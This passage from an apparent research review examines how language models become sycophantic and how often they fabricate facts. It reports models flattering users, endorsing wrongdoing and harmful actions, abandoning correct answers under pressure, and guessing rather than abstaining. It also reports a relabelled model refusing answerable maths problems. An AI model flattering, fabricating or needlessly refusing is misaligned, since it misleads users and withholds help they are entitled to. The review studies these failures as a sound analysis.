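| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

In all three, the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement concerns users who were right, and a good rater should reward agreement in those cases. The most worrying figure is the 23.4-point margin for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where people rate answers to their own prompts. It fits the idea that raters favor answers that agree with their own claims, but the support is weak because the overall margin is slightly larger in HH-RLHF. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train models on these ratings, but they point out that a model could still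 learn, from the many cases where the claim is valid, that agreement in general earns a reward.

A model can also become sycophantic from training data with no detectable sycophancy. The evidence comes from OLMo 3, an open model with public versions from each stage of training. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) traces its sycophantic agreement to direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a model on pairs of chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For most pairs, the developers took the chosen answer from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a much smaller Qwen model, without asking anyone which answer was better.

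*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes a search for the cause in those pairs. Removing the 30,000 pairs that a detector based on the model's internal activity rated most sycophantic made little difference. The behaviour of the models that had written the answers was a better predictor. In 15 training runs with different pairs of source models, the trained model was more sycophantic when the chosen answers came from a more sycophantic model than the rejected ones did. A developer who checks the training data for flattery would probably miss this.

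Developers also use models as raters, with written criteria for a good answer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 values that seemed likely to cause trouble, such as supportiveness and empathy, and asked Claude Opus to write criteria for each. The criteria for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong", though the request had not mentioned sycophancy. The team trained a small Llama model on the resulting scores. It agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts after training with criteria that emphasised the value, and on 36.9% after training with criteria that emphasised its opposite. The gap was small, even though the team had chosen the values to produce one, but it was still growing when training stopped.

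### Giving way before any ratings

*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) is the most detailed study of when sycophancy appears. It covers 741 checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in training) from 30 open models.

In one of the test conversations, a user describes putting peanuts instead of chocolate chips in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asks whether this was wrong or acceptable. The experimenters write the assistant's first answer, such as "wrong". The user then states the opposite opinion without a reason, asks "Are you sure?", or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. The experimenters measure how much more often the model abandons the first verdict under pressure than after the neutral remark. This comparison is essential because an early version of OLMo 3 dropped the verdict 46% of the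 time even after the neutral remark.

In most of the models, the tendency to give way was present before post-training, but it arose at different points:

- In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when the developers began to mix instructions and answers into the late pretraining text.
- K2-Horizon 3.7B gave way from the earliest version available.
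- Apertus 8B showed little of it until post-training, when training on example answers raised the effect from 10 to 27 points.

Post-training then changed the effect by a median of 11 points, raising it in some models and lowering it in others. The effect moved in opposite directions in two versions of OLMo 3 built on the same base. So for this kind of yielding, ratings usually adjust a tendency that already exists.

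This result need not contradict the finding that OLMo 3 becomes sycophantic during preference optimisation, because the two studies measured different things. Huang and Cai supplied the first answer and counted every change, including those from a wrong verdict to a right one. The other study used factual questions with known answers. A third study, *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026), compared 13 checkpoints from five model families. According to Huang and Cai's summary, base models rarely gave up their own correct answers when a user merely questioned them, but post-trained models did. The most likely interpretation is that models learn early to follow a stated opinion and later to abandon a correct answer because someone doubts it.

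Post-training has a much clearer effect on which questions a model gives way on. Hermes 3 and Meta's own Instruct model are both built on Llama 3.1 8B. On the peanut question, Hermes 3's chance of changing its verdict rose from 12% to 94% in response to an opposing opinion, while the chance for Meta's model rose only from 49% to 60%. Two models with the same base and similar average scores can therefore have different weak points, and testing one may not reveal where the other will fail.

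Huang and Cai used 240 moral questions and a smaller set of tests on factual claims, all of which required a choice between two words, so their results may not carry over to open-ended advice. Huang and Cai also can't isolate the cause of each change, because data, methods and training time all varied together.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the best-known case of a company accidentally making a model more sycophantic, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. GPT-4o was then the main model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

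OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including signals for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, and also changed memory and how recent the model's information was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' feedback can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI thought this had probably made the sycophancy worse. Experiments by Myra Cheng and colleagues also found that people rate flattering answers more highly.

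The explanation fits the mathematics of amplification, but OpenAI called it an early assessment and reported no experiment that separated the effects of the changes. The company's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, had said more generally that qualities such as being supportive can have unintended side effects.

OpenAI had tested the update before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company gave more weight to the positive numbers and released it. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on ratings and usage, and a flattering model can do well on both.

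By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the worst effects. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It later promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user trials go well.

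### Warmth and personal information

Further training can make a finished assistant more sycophantic even without ratings. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) told GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations in a warmer tone without changing their meaning or facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies, including GPT-4o itself and versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen.

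The warmer models gave wrong answers more often than the originals, by an average of 7.4 percentage points, on questions about general knowledge, medicine, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. These questions contained no opinion from the user, so the extra errors were a loss of accuracy, not sycophancy. The difference grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In a separate comparison, it was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

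Several checks point to warmth as the cause. Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. The warm models gave shorter answers, but the average effect fell only to 7 points after adjusting for length. The warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model on the knowledge test, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the damage.

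People often soften or avoid hard truths when they want to be kind. Ibrahim and colleagues hypothesize that a model trained on human writing may have learned to do the same, so training it to be warmer could then also make it more likely to soften or avoid hard truths. The models they tested are now old, and companies may combine warmth with other training that protects accuracy. But a small firm that builds a companion app by adjusting an existing model could easily train it for warmth as they did.

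Information about the user can have a similar effect without any training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models prompts that invited inappropriate agreement, sometimes preceded by a one-paragraph profile of the invented user asking. The profile raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference, so personal details alone don't explain the increase. The profiles were synthetic and the prompts were designed to provoke agreement, so the result measures how sensitive the models are, not how often this happens to real users.

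### Giving way as a response to information

A user who objects may be right, so how far a model should change its view depends on how reliable the user is. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model is 90% sure of one of them. The user, who is right 60% of the time on such questions, prefers the other. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the model's odds should fall from 9:1 to 6:1. That leaves it 86% sure, so it should keep its answer. It should switch only if the user is right more than 90% of the time.

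Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that giving way on facts is a failure of in-context updating, an otherwise useful process, in which the model gives the user's claim too much weight. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6 (Luna and Terra) and two Claude models (Sonnet 5 and Opus 5) multiple-choice questions that each model had already answered correctly. They added a claim supporting a plausible wrong answer to each question and varied who was making it.

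An expert, a reference work or a lookup tool's result changed the models' answers far more often than the user did. The models followed a source more often when the prompt described it as more accurate. When a credible source and the user backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly adopted the source's. These results are hard to explain if the models were only trying to please the user.

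In another test, the models were told either that the user would see the answer or that only a private fact-checker would. The user's false claim had about the same influence both times. This is evidence against the idea that models adjust their answers to win approval from whoever is watching. But the ratings could still be a cause, because a habit that raters rewarded could persist even when the user won't see the answer.

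Because sycophancy and useful updating are linked, a model can score well on a sycophancy test partly by rarely changing its answers, even when it should. In a further comparison, half the suggestions were correct answers to questions the model had got wrong, and half were wrong answers to questions it had got right. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Claude Sonnet 5. But when the suggestion came from a credible source, Opus still adopted it only 27% of the time, compared with 98% for Sonnet.

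Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found a similar connection inside two small open models. Among each model's billions of weights (the numbers that training adjusts), they identified 1,000 that supported giving way to users and set them to zero. The models then gave way less, even on new questions and wordings, and did about as well as before on general tests. They also became less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources. When the team repeated the search using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the weights it selected were the same as in the original search. Repeating the original search with different examples gave an overlap of 70% to 85%, so the two behaviours depend on some of the same weights but not all.

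Evidence still does not explain all of the user's influence. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate probabilities in uncertain cases, such as how a negotiation would end or whether an action was moral. They compared the estimates when the prompt contained no opinion, a named third party's opinion, or the same opinion from the user. For GPT-4o-mini, the third party's opinion produced about four-fifths of the shift that the user's opinion did. For the small Llama 3.2 3B, almost all of the shift appeared only when the opinion was the user's. All six models shifted more for the user than for the third party. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad likewise found that an unsupported claim had more effect when it came from the user than from a neutral third party.

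The updating account also explains only part of sycophancy. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad found no consistent evidence that excessive praise for a user's work or excessive validation of their moral views depends on the same weights as giving way on facts.

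## How often do current models invent facts or flatter?

Leading models now seldom invent citations, but some still guess on more than half of the hard factual questions they can't answer. They are more likely than earlier models to keep a correct answer when challenged, but their praise now follows the user's preferences more closely. No single rate sums up either behaviour, because each published figure depends on which questions the testers chose, which replies they counted and what they used for comparison.

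### Guessing on hard questions

The most recent figures on fabrication come from AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs on new models. The firm keeps the test's 3,000 questions private. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the firm's description of its methods, each model answers every question once, in its own words and without tools such as web search. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers, as opposed to abstentions, among the questions that the model did not get right.

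In autumn 2026 this rate ranged from 4% to 59% among leading models. The November figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October ones from the firm's article on Gemini 4 Carbon. Effort is a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Month |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum effort) | 59% | November |
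| GPT-6.2 Sol (maximum effort) | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum effort) | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October |

A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. To find the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly, multiply its hallucination rate by the share it fails to get right. Suppose a bold model has an accuracy of 60% and a hallucination rate of 59%, while a cautious one has an accuracy of 45% and a rate of 4%. (The accuracies are invented.) The bold model is then wrong on 24% of all questions and the cautious one on 2%. On 1,000 questions, the results would look like this:

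| | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold model | 600 | 236 | 164 | 28% |
| Cautious model | 450 | 22 | 528 | 5% |

The last column matters most to a user who can't tell the right answers from the wrong ones. The bold model gives 150 more right answers than the cautious one, but also 214 more wrong ones. It is the better choice only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 0.7 times the benefit of a right one. That may be true in a pub quiz, but it is unlikely to be true for a question about a drug dose.

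The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better. If the cautious model learned the answers to 400 of the questions it had declined to answer, it would still give 22 wrong answers, but its rate would rise from 4% (22 of the 550 questions it didn't get right) to 15% (22 of 150). This effect could explain some of the differences between models, since GPT-6.2 Astra has the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Claude Fable 5.2, but it is unlikely to explain most of them. For 22 wrong answers in 1,000 to produce a rate of 59%, a model would need an accuracy of about 96%. On the knowledge questions of HLE-Diamond, another hard test, Artificial Analysis (2026) measured only 58% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 50% for GPT-6 Astra.

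Everyday error rates should be lower than these figures suggest. When the firm revised the test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy, so models face questions they can't answer far more often than they would in ordinary use. Many assistants can also search the web. The test does show what a model tends to do when it doesn't know the answer, and the leading developers have made very different choices about that.

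AA-Omniscience is also an exception to the usual scoring, which has no penalty for wrong guesses. It contributes up to 15 of the 100 points in the firm's Intelligence Index, a combined score for general ability, with 10 points for accuracy and 5 for a low hallucination rate. Guessing can lower a model's score on the index even when half the guesses are right. The bold model above would earn 8.05 of the 15 points. If it guessed on 100 of the questions it had left unanswered and got half of them right, its accuracy would rise to 65% and its hallucination rate to 82%, and its points would fall to 7.4.

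But the penalty has little effect on the overall ranking. A model that cut its rate from 59% to 4% without losing accuracy would gain only 2.75 points on the whole index. GPT-6.2 Astra came second overall despite having the highest rate in the table, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the best combined score on AA-Omniscience in October while guessing on half of the questions it failed. This ranking penalises errors, as Kalai and colleagues want prominent tests to do, but a developer can still reach the top with a model that guesses often.

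### Which published failings have faded

Many well-known findings about fabrication and sycophancy come from models that few people still use. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings about language models, including several on these two behaviours. They ran the original set-ups on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. For each finding, they fitted a trend line to the effect by model release date, then compared the effect's level at the end of September 2026 with its level in the original paper.

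A finding counted as expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained. By that standard, 44% of the findings had expired, 34% had weakened, 16% had persisted, and 6% had grown stronger.

Language models fabricate citations much less often than they did in 2023. That year, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, to write short literature reviews. They searched for every work it cited and found that 55% of the citations were fake. When Queen and Zou sent the same prompts to recent models such as GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, fabricated citations were rare, although some models still produced them. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a blog post on the study, describes the best current models as at or near zero. Invented references will still remain in circulation for a while. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, conservatively estimates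 that 146,932 of them appeared in papers in 2025 alone.

Models now fabricate less in niche subjects and invent fewer nonexistent software packages, but they still do both. The theory of fabrication may explain the difference. A better model can memorize more of the titles repeated in its training text, but it still learns little from a fact that appears only once. The literature-review prompts may also have been easy, since a model that chooses its own references can stick to famous ones. It doesn't have that choice when a lawyer or researcher needs a source for one particular claim.

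An effect can count as "expired" and still be sizable. A fifth of 55% is 11%, so a citation problem could meet the definition while one reference in nine was still fake, though Queen and Zou's results for the newest models are evidently much better than that. Because the definition depends on a trend across the panel, an effect can also expire while remaining strong in particular models. Developers had every reason to work on these problems because the findings are famous, so the same models may do worse on failings that no well-known paper has described.

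Six of the eleven findings on sycophancy and deception have expired, including models' tendency to abandon correct answers when challenged. But praise that follows the user's preference has increased. This is one of only three findings in the whole set that grew stronger. Another is that models acting as judges favour their own output. Developers may have trained mainly against the kind of sycophancy that is easiest to score, which would explain why some sycophancy fell while praise rose. Queen and Zou did not test that explanation, and the rise in praise could equally come from training models to be pleasant.

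At least one current model still gives way to users on facts. In the comparison by Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted most of the answers that users suggested. A model may keep its answer when a user merely objects but change it when the user proposes a specific alternative, because the proposal gives it something to switch to.

### What a flip rate hides

The usual measure of how readily a model gives way to users is its flip rate, the share of answers it changes after an objection. Two very different models can have the same flip rate. Suppose each answers 100 questions, gets 80 right, and then hears an objection to every answer. One corrects its 20 wrong answers and ends with 100 right, while the other changes 20 right answers to wrong ones and ends with 60. Both have a flip rate of 20%. A model that never changed an answer would have a perfect flip rate of zero but end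 with 80 right, 20 fewer than the first model.

Many researchers count only the answers that were right to begin with. This separates the first two cases, but it still gives a perfect score to a model that never accepts a correction. *SycoBench-600* (Sinha, 2026) therefore measures "correction selectivity", the ability to accept correct suggestions while resisting incorrect ones. The test has 600 multiple-choice items across eight subject areas and three levels of difficulty. It applies three kinds of pressure: an expression of doubt, an appeal to authority and an explicit wrong suggestion. Each is worded in three ways so that results don't depend on one phrasing.

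Sinha tested seven widely used assistants and found substantial differences in how readily they changed their answers and how well they told good corrections from bad ones. Assistants that changed their answers more readily were not necessarily better at telling the two apart. The 600 test items come from only 272 distinct questions, and errors on related items are likely to be correlated, so the test provides less evidence than 600 independent questions would.

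Even when both rates are known, which model is better depends on who is using it. In a hypothetical example, model A accepts 90% of correct suggestions and 60% of wrong ones, while model B accepts 30% of correct suggestions and 5% of wrong ones. Users speak up only when they disagree with the model, and in each disagreement either the user or the model is right. The table shows the net change in right answers after 100 suggestions.

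| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Users are right half the time | +15 | +12.5 |
| Users are right one time in five | −30 | +2 |

A specialist checking a draft in their own field would do slightly better with model A, but a member of the public asking about tax law would be much safer with model B. A single flip rate, measured on questions where the user is always wrong, would simply rank B first.

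A flip rate also counts plain instability as sycophancy unless it is compared with the effect of a neutral remark, as Huang and Cai do. It also requires a first answer that the tester can mark right or wrong. If someone asks whether they treated a friend badly, the model may flatter them in its first reply, and a flip rate would miss this because there was no correct answer to abandon.

### Siding with people who are in the wrong

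For personal advice, researchers can compare models with people. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, did this for 11 models in a study that *Science* published in March. They used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 open-ended requests for advice, with replies from Reddit users or professional columnists for comparison
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, all with the verdict that they had
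- 6,560 statements describing potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document

The main measure is the endorsement rate. Among replies that explicitly approve or disapprove of the user's action, it is the share that approve. On the requests for advice, people's rate was 39%, and the models' was 48% higher on average. The models sided with the user in 51% of the Reddit posts and endorsed 47% of the harmful actions.

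Models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, and the details of the study suggest that this means 49 percentage points, not a relative increase. The study's chart for the advice requests labels each model with its difference from the 39% human baseline. On the Reddit posts the human baseline is zero, so a relative increase can't be calculated. Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* explains that the 49% covers these two sets together, which fits differences of 48 points on the advice requests and 51 on the Reddit posts. The models' rate on advice requests was therefore about 87%, more than twice the human rate. Most readers would take the 49% as a relative increase, which would put that rate at only about 58%.

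The finding is also less dramatic because the endorsement rate covers only replies that took an explicit stance. The typical model took one on about 885 of the 3,027 advice requests and 1,432 of the 6,560 harmful statements. Explicit approval made up only around a quarter of all replies to the advice requests and a tenth of all replies to the harmful statements. Many of the remaining replies may still have encouraged the user, for instance by helping with a plan without questioning it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues counted these replies in various ways and report in their 2025 preprint that models still endorsed users far more than people did. But the model that did the scoring could not reliably distinguish unstated approval from neutrality.

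The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero because Cheng and colleagues chose posts whose top-voted comment had condemned the poster. A random panel of readers would probably have defended some of the posters. The team checked their conclusion against the judgments of online crowdworkers, and it held. In the main test, the models had to reply with only a verdict. When they could answer freely, their endorsement rate was slightly higher, at 56%.

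The age of the models is a more serious limitation. Between March and August 2025, Cheng and colleagues tested four commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash) and seven open ones from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen. The GPT-4o version dated from November 2024, before the flattering update that OpenAI withdrew. None of these is a leading model now. Queen and Zou found an increase in praise, which is a reason to doubt that the problem has gone away, but it does not show that today's models would still endorse 51% of the Reddit posts.

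### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng and colleagues also ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit users had judged that the poster was in the wrong. Each participant read a reply that either approved of the poster's behaviour or criticised it. In the third, 800 people described a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a model for eight rounds.

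People who received approval rated themselves as more in the right, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on a seven-point scale. They were also 0.5 to 1.5 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. Both effects were smallest in the conversations about real conflicts. In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

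Knowing that the reply came from a machine did not protect people from its influence. In one experiment, the half of participants who believed a person had written the reply trusted it more than those who believed an AI system had, but both groups changed their judgments by about the same amount. A warm, human-like style did not affect those judgments either, so a company could remove the friendly tone without removing the harm.

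The participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality and, in the real-conflict experiment, were 13% more likely to say they would use the flattering model again for similar questions. They rarely seemed to notice the bias. Cheng and colleagues found that 7% of those who had talked to the flattering model spontaneously described it as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8% of those who had talked to the critical model.

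The experiments can't separate the effect of flattery from the effect of criticism because they had no neutral condition. In the conversations, the team told one version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, whatever the user described, so the second version was no more honest than the first. Some of the difference between the groups may come from people softening their position after criticism rather than hardening it after praise. Cheng and colleagues report that readers often took neutral replies as approval, so a neutral condition would be hard to create. The study also measured intentions immediately after one exchange, and people may behave differently a week later.

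### Several kinds of flattery, several rankings

*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested the same 11 models in 2025 for four forms of flattery other than endorsing a user's actions. It draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. A model can protect a user's face by validating their feelings, giving vague suggestions instead of clear guidance, accepting their framing of the problem, or siding with them in a moral conflict whichever side they are on.

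On the open-ended advice requests, the models validated the user in 72% of replies, compared with 22% for people. They were indirect in 84%, compared with 21%, and accepted the user's framing in 88%, compared with 60%. The table gives results for the four commercial models and the average for all 11. The first three rows show percentage points above the rate for people.

| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | All 11 |
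|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation, advice requests | 54 | 52 | 56 | 44 | 50 |
| Indirectness, advice requests | 60 | 35 | 78 | 32 | 63 |
| Accepting the framing, Reddit posts | 26 | −21 | 34 | 41 | 34 |
| Accepting unfounded assumptions, points above 50% | 32 | 28 | 34 | 45 | 36 |
| Clearing both sides of a conflict, % of pairs | 15 | 15 | 40 | 22 | 48 |

GPT-5 gave the clearest guidance on the advice requests but was also the most likely to accept an unfounded assumption, such as a user's belief that constant self-improvement had ruined their love life. Gemini challenged the framing of the Reddit posts more often than people did, yet it validated users on ordinary advice requests about as much as the other models did. Because a model's results can differ this much between measures, a buyer who looked at only one row could pick the wrong model for the job.

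The last row shows the results of a test meant to avoid relying on Reddit's moral standards. The team took 1,591 posts in which the forum had cleared the author and had GPT-4o rewrite each one from the wrongdoer's point of view. A model with any consistent standard should clear at most one side. On average, the models cleared both in 48% of the pairs, although the figure for Claude and Gemini was only 15%.

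A model could also clear both sides because it treats any account it reads as true, not because it defers to the user. One of the team's results suggests this. When they rewrote the prompts in the third person, so that the user was no longer a party to the conflict, GPT-4o's rate of clearing both sides fell only from 40% to 35%, and the rate for the 70-billion-parameter Llama model barely changed. GPT-4o's rate of validating both sides fell much further, from 69% of pairs to 29%. Comforting language thus seems to depend on the user's involvement, while much of the lenient judgment may come from reading only one side of the story. The advice is just as bad for the user either way, but the two problems probably need different remedies.

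### Why developers' own scores look so much lower

Anthropic used an automatic classifier to measure sycophancy in real conversations in which people asked for guidance, and reported in 2026 that 9% were sycophantic. The share was 25% for conversations about relationships and 38% for those about spirituality, where facts seldom settle a disagreement.

The overall figure is compatible with the much higher 51% on the Reddit posts because every one of those posts came from someone the forum had judged to be in the wrong, while many people who ask for guidance have done nothing wrong and hold reasonable views. If 15% of users were in the wrong and a model sided with 60% of them, 9% of all conversations would be sycophantic. The rate on real conversations estimates how often the problem occurs overall, while the rate on difficult prompts estimates how often it affects the people who most need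 to be told they are wrong.

A classifier's mistakes matter more when the behaviour it detects is uncommon. Suppose a classifier flags 9% of conversations as sycophantic. If it catches 90% of sycophantic conversations but also wrongly flags 5% of the others, the true rate is about 4.7%. If it catches half of the sycophantic conversations and raises no false alarms, the true rate is 18%. A reader who doesn't know the classifier's error rates can't tell which of these figures is right.

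When a developer reports a score close to zero on its own test, the meaning depends on how the test is scored. On ELEPHANT, zero means that the model protects the user's face as often as people do, so a model with that score would still accept the user's framing on 60% of advice requests. On a test of factual pushback, zero may mean that the model never gave up a correct answer, which a stubborn model would also achieve. Another developer might get a low score by counting only the replies that a grading model rated severely sycophantic.

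Results depend just as much on which behaviour is tested. OpenAI claimed at GPT-5's release that the model minimised sycophancy, but Cheng, Yu and colleagues still found high rates of the kinds they measured. Both could be right if OpenAI tested different behaviour. The University of Arizona also reports that pressure built up over a conversation can expose weaknesses that single-exchange tests miss.

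Two scores are comparable only if they come from the same prompts, grader and baseline, and developers' own tests rarely share all three. ELEPHANT's data and code are public, so outsiders can run it on any new model, but developers can also train a model to pass it. Artificial Analysis reduces that risk in its fabrication test by keeping the questions private.

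## How far can training reduce these behaviours?

Training can remove more than half of a model's wrong answers to factual questions, though it also removes a few right ones. It can also reduce sycophancy, but often only the forms that appear in the training examples, and some methods make models worse at accepting valid corrections. Most of the detailed evidence comes from small open models, because outside researchers can retrain only models whose weights are public.

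### Teaching a model to abstain

The simplest method is to find out what a model doesn't know and train it to say so. The developer asks the model each training question many times, replaces the correct answer with "I don't know" wherever the model keeps failing, and trains it on the edited answers. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) sampled 256 answers to each question and relabelled only the questions that the model got wrong every time. A developer without an answer key could look for questions on which the model's answers disagree, but would miss false answers that the model gives consistently.

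Reinforcement learning can teach a model to abstain without relabelling. The model makes several attempts at a question, a checker scores each one, and training makes the above-average attempts more likely. Wei and colleagues gave 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer.

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a question and is right twice, wrong five times and abstains once. The average score is −3/8, so abstaining scores above average and becomes more likely. If the model is instead right five times and wrong twice, the average is +3/8 and abstaining becomes less likely. The model therefore learns to abstain on questions where its answers have less than a 50% chance of being right.

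Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on one collection of factual questions, then tested them on new questions from that collection and on three other collections. For comparison, they also trained each model with a reward that gave −1 for both abstaining and answering wrongly. The table shows average results when the models had no documents to consult.

| | Llama: right | Llama: wrong | Llama: abstained | Qwen: right | Qwen: wrong | Qwen: abstained |
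|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Reward for right answers only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
| Relabelling | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Reward with a neutral score for abstaining | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

When abstaining earned a neutral score, Llama gave 33 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only one fewer right answer. Qwen gave four fewer right answers, a drop of nearly a fifth.

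Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives lacked a comparison of otherwise identical models, which this experiment also provides. When abstaining scored no better than a wrong answer, both models almost stopped abstaining and gave more wrong answers than before training. *KARL* (2026) reports the same loss of abstention early in training when right answers earned a reward of 1 and everything else earned 0.

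The trained models are still unreliable. After training, 40% of the answers Llama gave were wrong, down from 62%. When it had documents to work from, training reduced its wrong answers from 54.1% to 18.8% of questions and raised its right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%. Even then, 30% of the answers it gave were wrong.

### Choosing how cautious to be

A developer can make a model more or less cautious by changing the score for abstaining. At half a point, answering is worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right, and at minus half a point, 25% is enough. Wei and colleagues tried all three scores on one collection of questions, with documents available:

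| Score for abstaining | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the score for abstaining from −0.5 to 0 is worthwhile for almost any use, because it removes 7.5 wrong answers per 100 questions and only about one right answer. Raising it from 0 to +0.5 removes another 3.6 wrong answers but also 6.1 right ones, which is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.7 times as much harm as a right one does good. Wei and colleagues prefer a score of 0 because their main measure gives right and wrong answers equal weight, but a hospital pharmacy would probably choose the more cautious model trained with +0.5. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also found, across several models and datasets, that the score for abstaining directly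 controls this trade-off.

Researchers disagree about whether one fixed score is enough. *KARL* argues that it isn't and adapts the reward to what the model knows. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026), which trains models that search for information, sets a separate score for each question. It estimates the model's chance *p* of answering correctly and sets the reward for abstaining at 1 − *p*. On a question that the model gets right 20% of the time, abstaining earns 0.8 points and answering earns 0.2 on average. At 70%, abstaining earns 0.3 and answering averages 0.7. The method also lowers the reward for abstaining when the model starts to abstain too often, and raises it when the model abstains too rarely.

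One weakness of this approach is that the estimate is made before training, which may change what the model knows. Wei and colleagues found that their three-way reward worked slightly less well when they gave extra credit for abstaining on questions the model had failed in advance, and they blame the outdated estimates.

### Refusing answerable questions

Training a model to abstain can make it refuse questions that it could have answered. Wei and colleagues tested a model that solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K before training. The version trained with relabelling abstained on 91.3% and solved only 2.4%, although the training had used factual questions and no mathematics. The version trained with the three-way reward solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

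This is probably because relabelling gives the model many examples of "I don't know" but never penalises it for saying this when it can answer. Under the three-way reward, abstaining unnecessarily earns less than answering correctly.

A low rate of wrong answers can hide this damage. In the first table, Qwen gave slightly fewer wrong answers with relabelling than with the three-way reward (11.3% against 12.9%), but only about half as many right ones. If a developer published only the rate of wrong answers, the less useful model would look better.

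### What developers report about released models

System cards, in which developers publish test results for new models, suggest that fabrication has fallen in commercial models. But comparing versions doesn't show how much of the fall came from abstention training, greater knowledge or better use of search.

Aigazine reports results from OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2, an older model. OpenAI used thousands of prompts designed to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, and an AI grader with web access checked the answers.

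| | Incorrect claims | Responses with at least one major error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Thinking | 1.1% | 7.3% |
| GPT-5.1 Thinking | 1.5% | 8.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.8% | 5.8% |

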